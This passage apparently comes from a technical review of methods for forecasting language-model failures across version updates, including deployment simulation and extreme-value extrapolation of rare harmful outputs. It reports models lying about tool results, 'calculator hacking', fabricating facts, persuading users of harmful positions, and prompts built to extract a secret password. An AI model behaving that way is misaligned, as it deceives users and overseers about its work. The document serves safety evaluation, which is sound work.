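| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | 29.3% | 41.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 29.1% | 29.4% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | 28.3% | 30.2% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 23.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | 27.4% | 44.9% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | 24.7% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

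Accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. In the most extreme case, Mistral's accuracy on MATH went up by 1.8 points although the new version failed on 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved.

The old version probably got some of the lost answers right by luck. The models scored only a little above chance on GPQA, so many of its correct answers there may have been guesses. If both versions had guessed independently among four options, the new version would have missed three quarters of the questions the old version got right.

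### Predicting which answers an update will break

Sheng and Lu then tested measurements that might identify the negative flips. The simplest is the new version's confidence, which is the probability of its chosen option on a multiple-choice question, or the average log-probability per token of a written answer. Other measurements compare the two versions on the same text. Likelihood drift takes the new version's answer $y$, which has $T$ tokens, and measures how much more probable it is under the new version than under the old one:

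$$\Delta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\log p_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr].$$

A drift of 0.5 means the new version typically gave each token about 1.65 times the probability the old version did. Representation drift measures how far the model's last-layer activations moved between versions.

A signal can have a high AUROC just because it overlaps with the model's confidence. To rule this out, the researchers trained one logistic regression on the new version's confidence and another on confidence plus the signal, then compared their AUROCs on held-out questions. They used only questions that the old version had answered correctly, so the task was to distinguish the questions the new version got wrong from those it still got right. The table gives the AUROC for confidence alone, followed by the change from adding likelihood drift for written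 answers.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GPQA | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K | 0.76 (−0.005) | 0.65 (−0.007) | 0.69 (+0.037) | 0.78 (+0.003) | 0.62 (−0.065) |
| MATH | 0.68 (+0.079) | 0.61 (+0.007) | 0.63 (+0.059) | 0.57 (−0.007) | 0.67 (+0.055) |
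| HumanEval | 0.80 (−0.012) | 0.76 (+0.035) | 0.70 (−0.112) | 0.75 (+0.042) | 0.42 (+0.215) |
| MBPP | 0.69 (+0.069) | 0.76 (+0.020) | 0.79 (−0.023) | 0.66 (+0.103) | 0.62 (+0.075) |

No signal was best for all tasks or all updates. Confidence was hard to improve on for multiple-choice questions and GSM8K. Likelihood drift added more than 0.05 for three of the five updates on MATH and three on MBPP. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 on MATH, likelihood drift added nothing, while one form of representation drift added 0.135. Combining several cross-version signals rarely beat using the best single one.

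The HumanEval figures are weak evidence because each update produced only 10 to 17 negative flips. For Mistral, with 10 negative flips and 33 answers that stayed correct, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.10. Gemma's large gain also started from a baseline AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

Directly comparing the two versions' answer probabilities on MMLU-Pro gave AUROCs between 0.94 and 1.00. Sheng and Lu report this result separately because the comparison detects a flip that has already happened. If the old version was right and the new one picks a different option, the new one must be wrong.

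Most of the other signals are not forecasts from the input either. Measuring confidence in a written answer requires the finished answer, and every cross-version signal requires running both versions. The old version's confidence comes closest to a forecast, because a developer could measure it before the new version exists. Low confidence by the old version identified negative flips with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.54 to 0.68 on GSM8K. On the programming benchmark MBPP, the AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.70 for four of the five updates and 0.48 for Gemma's. On HumanEval, the other programming benchmark, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.64 and was close to chance for most updates.

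All these AUROCs cover only questions that the old version got right, and an operator usually does not know which those are. When Sheng and Lu included every question, the AUROC of the new version's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, because the new version also has low confidence on the many questions that both versions get wrong. The AUROC of likelihood drift alone sometimes fell less. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, it went from 0.80 to 0.76 on HumanEval, but from 0.75 to 0.63 on MBPP.

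### Sending risky requests to the old version

An operator who can identify likely flips could send those requests to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests in three cases.

| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired, cross-version signal | Flips repaired, new version's confidence | Accuracy change, cross-version signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
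| Llama 3 → 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Choosing requests at random would repair about 10% of the flips. Even a much better way of choosing may not raise accuracy, because the old version gets some requests wrong that the new one gets right. In the Llama case, the fallback repaired eight answers and spoiled eight others. In the Gemma case, it repaired five and spoiled two, a net gain of three programs out of 164. The researchers picked the signal for each case after seeing the results, so the fallback would probably help less with a new update.

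For serious misbehavior, falling back to the old version could be worthwhile even if it lowered accuracy, since a weaker answer usually does less damage than a dangerous one. But the operator would need evidence that the old version is safe on the requests sent to it. If the signal for falling back depends on comparing the two versions, the operator would also have to run both on every request.

### What carries over from other models

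Predicting whether an unfamiliar model will answer correctly seems easier than predicting what an update will break. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on eight models' graded answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, to estimate the chance that a named model's answer was correct. On two models absent from the training data, Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B, its AUROC was 0.876 and 0.877. Predictors trained on each of those models' own graded answers scored 0.853 and 0.876.

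Changing the questions hurt the predictions more than changing the model. On TriviaQA, a collection of factual questions, the predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA itself. But its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the average difference to 3.1 points. Cross-project defect predictors had also ranked well but given inaccurate probabilities.

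The predictor reads the model's answer and can check it against its own knowledge, so it is more like a grader than a forecaster. Xiao and colleagues also trained predictors that received only the question and the model's name. For these predictors, training on many models' records improved accuracy by about two percentage points over training on one model's. The same subjects tend to be easy for different models, and in ten MMLU subjects the standard deviation of accuracy across models was less than five points. The model's name mattered little for ranking, since removing it from a predictor that also had the question and the chosen option lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. The tests on unfamiliar models used the predictor that reads full answers, so they do not show how well a question-only forecaster would transfer.

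These results fit with Sheng and Lu's if models share most of what makes a question difficult, while an update changes the outcome mainly on borderline questions. Suppose a test has 600 easy questions that both versions get right, 200 hard ones that both get wrong, and 200 borderline ones of which each version gets a random half right. Both versions have an accuracy of 70%, and 50 of the old version's 700 correct answers are lost. A predictor trained on other models has learned to tell the three groups apart but knows nothing about either version. Its AUROC depends on what it has to predict:

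| Prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Which questions the new version will get wrong | 0.98 |
| Which of the old version's correct answers will be lost | 0.96 |
| Which questions are negative flips, without knowing what the old version got right | 0.71 |
| Which of the old version's correct borderline answers will be lost | 0.50 |

Shared difficulty narrows the search to 100 correct answers at risk, but it cannot predict which 50 of them the next version will get wrong. The fall from 0.96 to 0.71 resembles what happened to confidence on MMLU-Pro when the researchers included every question.

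An update could instead make the model fail 50 easy questions at random because the new version formats its answers differently. If nothing else changed, the same predictor would rank the lost answers slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.42. Records of other models would not help predict this kind of change. The HumanEval results look more like this case, but they depend on very few flips, and neither paper tested this explanation. A direct test would train a question-only predictor on other models and measure its AUROC on the flips from a real update.

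Similarly, other models' behavior may help predict some kinds of misbehavior but not others. In Blandfort and Pawar's comparison, it predicted cheating well but did not predict compliance with company policies at all.

### Predictors that go out of date

A software project keeps changing after a defect predictor has been trained on it. In *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?*, McIntosh and Kamei (2018) studied 37,524 code changes in Qt and OpenStack, two fast-moving open-source projects. One year after training, the predictors were considerably worse at ranking changes by their risk of introducing a defect, and their probabilities were less accurate. The importance of features such as the size of a change and the programmer's experience also varied over time. McIntosh and Kamei advise retraining with data from the previous three months.

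Projects that change slowly may not need this. *Does chronology matter in JIT defect prediction?* (Jahanshahi, Jothimani and colleagues, 2021) found the same decay in Qt and OpenStack but no clear decay in Mozilla, PostgreSQL and two Eclipse projects, which were changing more slowly. In those four, predictors trained on the whole history did slightly better than ones trained on the latest six months, while recent data worked better in Qt and OpenStack.

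Bad labels probably caused some of the original decay. In *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2020) checked 1,880 of the OpenStack bug reports by hand and found that 29.1% did not describe bugs. Another 11.3% described bugs with causes outside the project, such as a change to an external library. Once they removed the bugs with outside causes, predictors still got worse after a year, but by less. An AI agent can also start failing because a website or tool has changed, and someone who compares versions carelessly would blame the new model.

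How often an AI developer retrains a forecaster should therefore depend on how much the model changes, and version numbers are a poor guide to that. The update from Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 was minor by version number, but it had the highest flip rate of the five updates on three of the six benchmarks.

The choice of test period can also change a result. *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models* (Bangash, Sahar and colleagues, 2019) tested five predictors on open-source releases from 1999 to 2009, always training on earlier releases and testing on later ones. One predictor had an F1 above 0.8 at one cutoff date and about 0.35 when the cutoff moved by six months. AUROC was much steadier, probably because, unlike F1, it doesn't depend on the base rate, which changed greatly between releases. In the Xalan project, 15% of the files in version 2.4 were defective,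 compared with 99% in version 2.7.

On average, the results of the time-ordered tests differed little from those of tests that ignored dates, and the best predictor stayed in first place. The order of the other predictors was unstable, and the one that came last when the tests ignored dates came second in two of the four time-ordered tests. A developer who checks a forecaster on only one model update may therefore get a result that doesn't show how well it works on other updates.

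### The same safety prompts on successive versions

Sheng and Lu's flips are wrong answers, not misbehavior. Other researchers have sent the same harmful prompts to successive versions of a model and often found the newer version less safe. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of unsafe requests, reports that the largest Llama model complied with 12% of the requests in its second generation and 35% in its third. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found similar declines in safety between versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

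Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, had people rate the responses of two generations of models to 726 prompts. Harmful responses were more common from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 than from 3.5. The raters judged the generations in separate rounds, so a change in their standards could explain part of the increase. Rates of harmful behavior can also change within months. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested the March, May and June 2025 releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The May release very often tried to persuade users of extremely harmful positions, and the June release did so much less often.

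However, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and harmful compliance vary less within a model family than between families. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, harmful compliance stayed below 0.12% on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups. But the *SORRY-Bench* figures also come from the Llama family, so stability on one kind of prompt is weak evidence of stability on another.

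These are all average rates, which can hide changes in both directions on individual prompts. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, sent 400 harmful prompts to four generations of Google's Gemma models and recorded harmful answers to 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6% of them. The first two generations could have failed on the same 21 prompts or on two entirely different sets of 21. The third must have failed on at least 24 prompts that the second had answered safely.

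Mitra also tried prompts developed against one generation on the others, and only 1.4% to 7.9% of them produced harmful answers. This suggests that many safety failures are specific to a version, but the evidence is weak. The prompts came from a search aimed at one model, and two automated graders agreed only slightly more than chance about which answers were harmful. So the detailed evidence on which individual inputs flip and how well anyone can predict them still concerns correctness.

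### A retest protocol

A developer can find out how a forecaster handles an update by running both versions on the same prompts:

1. Before the update, assemble a fixed panel of prompts that includes known failures, prompts with clean records and a random sample of ordinary use. Record the forecaster's score for each prompt.
2. Keep the panel out of the new version's training data, and add some fresh prompts at every update.
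3. Sample the same number of responses from both versions, in the same week and with the same settings and tools.
4. Have one grader label all the responses in mixed order, without knowing which version wrote them. People should check a sample from each version.
5. Compare the new version's failures on each prompt with the old version's, and compare the forecaster with a ranking based on the old version's failure rates.

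The fresh prompts in the second step show whether the new version is safer in general or only on requests that its developer has been watching. *RADE* (2026) makes a similar recommendation and suggests measuring change by the share of requests whose type of outcome differs between versions, such as when a refusal becomes an answer. This measure takes little work because nobody has to judge harm, but it misses cases where both versions answer and the new answer is worse.

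The old version's stored results are not enough for a comparison, so it needs to be run again. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a 10% chance of failure under both versions. With one response per version, about 90 prompts will pass under the old version and fail under the new one, although nothing has changed. A second run of the old version would also turn about 90 passes into failures, which shows how many to expect from chance. The service running the model can also change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which the paper attributes to possible silent changes in the infrastructure. Outside testers may have to do the second run before the new version arrives, because the old one may be withdrawn, as Google did with the earlier Gemini releases during the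 persuasion study.

To find out which prompts the new version handles worse, the developer needs many responses to each. If a prompt failed in 3 of 150 responses from the old version and 15 of 150 from the new one, chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 100 comparisons. A panel of 1,000 prompts could still contain several such gaps by chance, so the developer should collect new responses to the prompts that seem to have changed.

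When failures are rare, the negative flip rate is always small. If the old version fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts and the new version fails on 40, the rate cannot exceed 4.2% (40 of the 950 prompts the old version passed), even if all 40 failures are new. The share of the new version's failures that are new is more informative, and in this example it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The developer should first test the forecaster on the whole panel, where the old version's failure rates are a strong baseline. The developer should then test it on only the prompts where the old version had no recorded failures, which those rates cannot rank because they are all zero.

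A probe trained on the old version may not fit the new one. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 activations per token in each layer and Qwen3-8B has 4,096, so a probe for the first has the wrong number of weights for the second. Gemma's update had the same problem. Even if the number of activations stays the same, training may have changed what each one represents. A probe on the prompt can also be less accurate if the new version reasons for longer. The developer will usually have to train a new probe on some of the panel's fresh labels and test it on the rest, keeping all rewordings of a request in the same set.

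## Forecasting how often the model will fail after release

A panel that includes known failures shows which prompts a new version handles worse, but its failure rate is far higher than the one users will experience. To forecast the rate in ordinary use, a developer has to weight each input by how often users send it. If input $x$ makes up a share $D(x)$ of future traffic and has failure probability $p(x)$, the overall failure rate is

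$$r=\sum_x D(x)\,p(x).$$

A random sample of recent traffic contains the common kinds of future input in roughly the right proportions. The developer can estimate the average failure rate by collecting one response to each sampled input and counting the failures. Extra responses to the same input would improve the estimate of that input's failure probability, but responses to new inputs would improve the estimate of the average more.

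### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation applies this idea to an unreleased model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does it:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, with settings and tools as close as possible to those in real use.
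3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehavior, then count the responses that the grader flags. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The new model writes only one response per conversation, so the simulation leaves out how users would react to that response. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

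The researchers tested the method on the reasoning versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of behavior. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment and help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. In one of these, "calculator hacking", the model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The data did not include conversations with business customers, requests from outside software, conversations with attached files, or conversations with users who had not agreed to this use of their data.

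GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real responses, so a close match between the two failure rates is good evidence that the simulation resembles real use, but weaker evidence that either rate is correct.

### Predicting which problems will grow

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know which problems will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations that OpenAI selected because earlier models had misbehaved in them. Both methods covered nine categories of harmful content across three updates, giving 27 predictions.

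| Change in the real rate | Predictions | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

The simulation was much better at predicting the larger changes, which matter more. Part of its advantage came from extremism, where Challenging Prompts wrongly predicted no change three times because no model produced any extremist content on those prompts. Excluding extremism, the simulation correctly predicted nine of ten large changes and Challenging Prompts predicted seven. Across all tracked categories, including the deceptive behaviors that Challenging Prompts did not cover, the simulation correctly predicted 84% of changes of at least 1.5-fold.

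Forecasts of whether a failure will become more or less common compare the old model's simulated failure rate with the new model's. Any bias that affects both rates equally cancels out, so the direction of a change is easier to predict than the new rate itself.

### Comparing the forecasts with the previous model's rates

The forecast rates also look accurate at first. Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories and three releases, their correlation with the real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

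A much simpler forecast assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, this baseline did about as well as the simulation. The published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the baseline, and the median error was about 1.5-fold for both. The correlations are high mainly because some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others, and these differences tend to persist from one model to the next.

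The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The main test compared the two methods by log loss. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher ($p = 0.66$). If the methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time. The average depended heavily on a few categories. Compared with the other method, the simulation did best on lying about tools and worst on fabricated facts. Without fabricated facts, it would have had the lower average loss.

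Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the baseline in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the nine that changed less. Grouping the categories this way favors the simulation, because the baseline predicts no change, so its error is always at least 1.5-fold in the first group and smaller in the second. A developer also can't know before release which group a category belongs to.

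The previous-rate baseline has a serious weakness because it can never predict a change. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2, while a developer relying on the old rate would have had no warning. But the simulation can also be falsely reassuring. It predicted that calculator hacking would become much rarer, when the real rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

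### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one or because users send different requests after the release. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment as well as on the older ones. Write $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ for its simulated rate on its own, and $r(5.4)$ for its real rate. Then

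$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}=\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}.$$

The left side is the full error. The first factor on the right is the error from the environment, since the conversations come from the same deployment. The second is the error from the change in traffic, since the model and the environment are the same. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, the errors partly cancel.

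Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live service, which they have since fixed.

Before a release, a developer can check the simulation environment by simulating the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its real failure rate. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 and its real rate was 56.0, so the simulation missed about a third of the cases. The developer could correct for this by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. For GPT-5.4's harassment rate, this gives $56.0\times36.5/37.6\approx54$,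 much closer to the real 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. The same correction would have improved the forecasts for hate, violence and self-harm but worsened those for sexual content and non-violent crime.

Changes in traffic may matter more for other kinds of releases than for those in the study, which were all chat models from one series. A new product or tool could attract different requests. Using more recent conversations might reduce forecast errors caused by these changes. In most categories, the misbehavior rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also updated the models' instructions during those deployments.

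### How blind the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly, which made it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterwards. They filed the first version before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, 2026, after the two weeks of traffic that would test them. Nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind even though they came after the release. The original forecasts did not significantly beat either the previous-rate baseline ($p = 0.64$) or Challenging Prompts ($p = 0.13$).

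Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the baselines after seeing the results. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look worse than it was. Correcting this raised the $p$-value for the comparison with that baseline from 0.20 to 0.66. The other correction improved the rate estimates based on Challenging Prompts. The simulation still beat those estimates in six of nine categories ($p = 0.047$), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes.

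The researchers also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior would appear in GPT-5.4 more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 responses, and their audit of real conversations found none. A behavior at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 responses, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The calculation assumes that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this is limited, because the only new misbehavior in the whole period was calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. A test showed that the audit would have found calculator hacking before release, but the behavior was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the test.

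### Simulating agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they edit files and send requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model actually do this could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

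They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated versions of the same session and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would give. But the researchers had tuned the simulator against this test, and a session can look real without producing realistic misbehavior. As a more direct check, they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own sessions. The simulated rates of misbehavior were just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

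OpenAI already reports such results when it releases a model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses would break the harassment policy before other safeguards took effect. OpenAI called the simulation "still experimental" and warned of significant biases. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Because this result compares models on employees' work, it doesn't give the rate customers should expect.

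### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay a company's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 rewrite the last response in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on the rewritten responses were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

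Some errors were much larger than these averages. In a related analysis that included more models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for six agent-related categories, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages, so they contain little of the long, tool-heavy work that people now give to models.

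Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which makes some deception harder to grade. In the study by Williams and colleagues, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the deceptive behaviors from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that accuracy fell most in cases where a model concealed its uncertainty.

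Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. But they had no private data from the other companies, so they could not check whether the ranking matched those models' behavior in real use.

### From category rates back to individual inputs

Deployment simulation forecasts how often each kind of misbehavior will occur, but not which inputs will cause it. Even a perfect forecast of 36.5 cases of harassment per 100,000 responses would not help an operator decide which requests to hold back.

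Failures found in a model's responses could help train a forecaster to predict whether a given input will cause one, but there are few of them. If 0.0365% of responses contain harassment, 200,000 responses would include only 73 examples.

A forecaster for individual inputs could in turn make the simulation cheaper. The forecaster in the earlier example of a million inputs flagged about 1% of traffic, and those inputs accounted for 90% of the failures. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the overall rate, which is one in 10,000. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about ten failures, for a typical error of 32%. The developer could instead test 23,000 flagged and 77,000 unflagged conversations and weight each group's failure rate by its share of traffic:

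$$\hat r=0.0101\,\hat r_{\text{flagged}}+0.9899\,\hat r_{\text{unflagged}}.$$

The typical error falls to 13%. Random sampling would need about 600,000 conversations to match that. The developer has to score about 2.3 million conversations to find enough flagged ones, but the model only has to answer 100,000 of them. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where the developer would expect to find less than one failure. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of deliberately uneven sampling for future versions of their method.

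### Extrapolating to the worst input

OpenAI says its simulations cannot measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such failures by extrapolation. Their method estimates how large the highest failure probability among the inputs will become as the number of inputs grows, whereas Logit Path Extrapolation estimates the failure probability of a single input.

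The tester first estimates the failure probability $p$ of each test input and converts it to a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

using natural logarithms. A failure probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, one in a thousand has −1.9, 50% has 0.37 and 99% has 4.6.

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of inputs that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as the worst flood in a century, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at high scores:

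$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,$$

where $a$ is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among $n$ inputs, about one should be in the top $1/n$, so they set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for the score:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

(Their paper prints this formula with the sign of $b$ reversed.) Converting the score back gives the forecast for the worst input, $p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

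Suppose the fitted line has $a=-4$ and $b=-10$. For 100 inputs, $\log n$ is 4.61, so the score is $(4.61-10)/4=-1.35$ and the failure probability is about 2%.

| Number of inputs | Score of the worst input | Its failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.35 | 2% |
| 1,000 | −0.77 | 11% |
| 10,000 | −0.20 | 30% |
| 100,000 | 0.38 | 50% |

A tester who tries 1,000 inputs might find none that makes the model fail more than about 11% of the time, yet still forecast that 100,000 similar inputs will include one that makes it fail half the time. This forecast is imprecise because it relies on a line through ten points. If the line passed through the same score at 1,000 inputs but had a different slope, the forecast failure rate for the worst of 100,000 inputs would be 42% with a slope of −5 or 63% with a slope of −3, instead of 50% with a slope of −4.

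Inputs that each rarely cause a failure can together make one likely. If 100,000 inputs each have a failure probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the worst input. They estimate the combined risk by drawing simulated failure probabilities from the test results and the fitted line.

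### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested the method mainly on versions of Claude. In most experiments, they defined a "failure" as the model producing one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate that sentence's probability from the model's token probabilities without sampling any responses.

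Of the straight-line method's forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of models and sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores follow a bell curve, had an average error of about 250-fold and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

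A smaller experiment used a more realistic definition of failure. The researchers sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word from the harmful instructions. The forecasts for the worst request were wrong by 0.17 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They were right 75% of the time about whether its failure probability would exceed 50%.

All these tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of inputs, while going from 1,000 inputs to a billion is a millionfold increase. The test inputs and the later inputs also came from the same source. Real attackers change their requests when the first ones don't work, and Jones and colleagues did not test for that. Finally, $n$ counts only inputs of the kind tested, so a developer who wants to know the risk from requests for chlorine gas recipes still has to predict how many people will ask for one.

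### When a rare kind of failure is missing from the test

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out why these forecasts go wrong. Even with a perfect line, the result is a typical value and not an upper limit. The chance that at least one of $n$ inputs has a score above $\psi_n$ is

$$1-\left(1-\frac1n\right)^n\approx63\%.$$

In the worked example, the worst of 100,000 inputs was forecast to have a 50% probability of causing a failure. Even if the line were exactly right, that probability would be above 72% in 1 in 20 groups of 100,000 inputs, and below 41% in another 1 in 20.

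Schwarzer and Niekum show that fitting a line to the ten highest scores tends to overestimate the worst score for almost any realistic sample size, so the forecast usually errs on the side of caution. One reason is that the formula divides by the slope. If the true slope is −4, an estimate of −3 raises the forecast by more than an estimate of −5 lowers it. The forecast is even further above the true value if high scores become rare faster than the line predicts. If they become rare more slowly, that error partly offsets the bias.

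The more dangerous error occurs when the test set contains no examples of a rare type of input that often fails. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A test with 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing no such request, so the fitted line will usually not account for them. A deployment with 100,000 requests will contain about ten. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's illustrations, a small language model had to keep a password secret, and a few of the prompts were designed to extract it. A line fitted without those prompts predicted that the worst prompt would have about a 35% chance of revealing the password, but the actual chance was about 93%.

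To fix this, the tester has to look for unusual types of input and estimate separately how common each one is and how often it makes the model fail. Collecting more responses to the same test inputs would not help. Schwarzer and Niekum also measured several properties of WildChat conversations, such as the length and toxicity of responses, and found that the shape of the distribution varied greatly between properties, so a line that works for one kind of misbehavior may not work for another.

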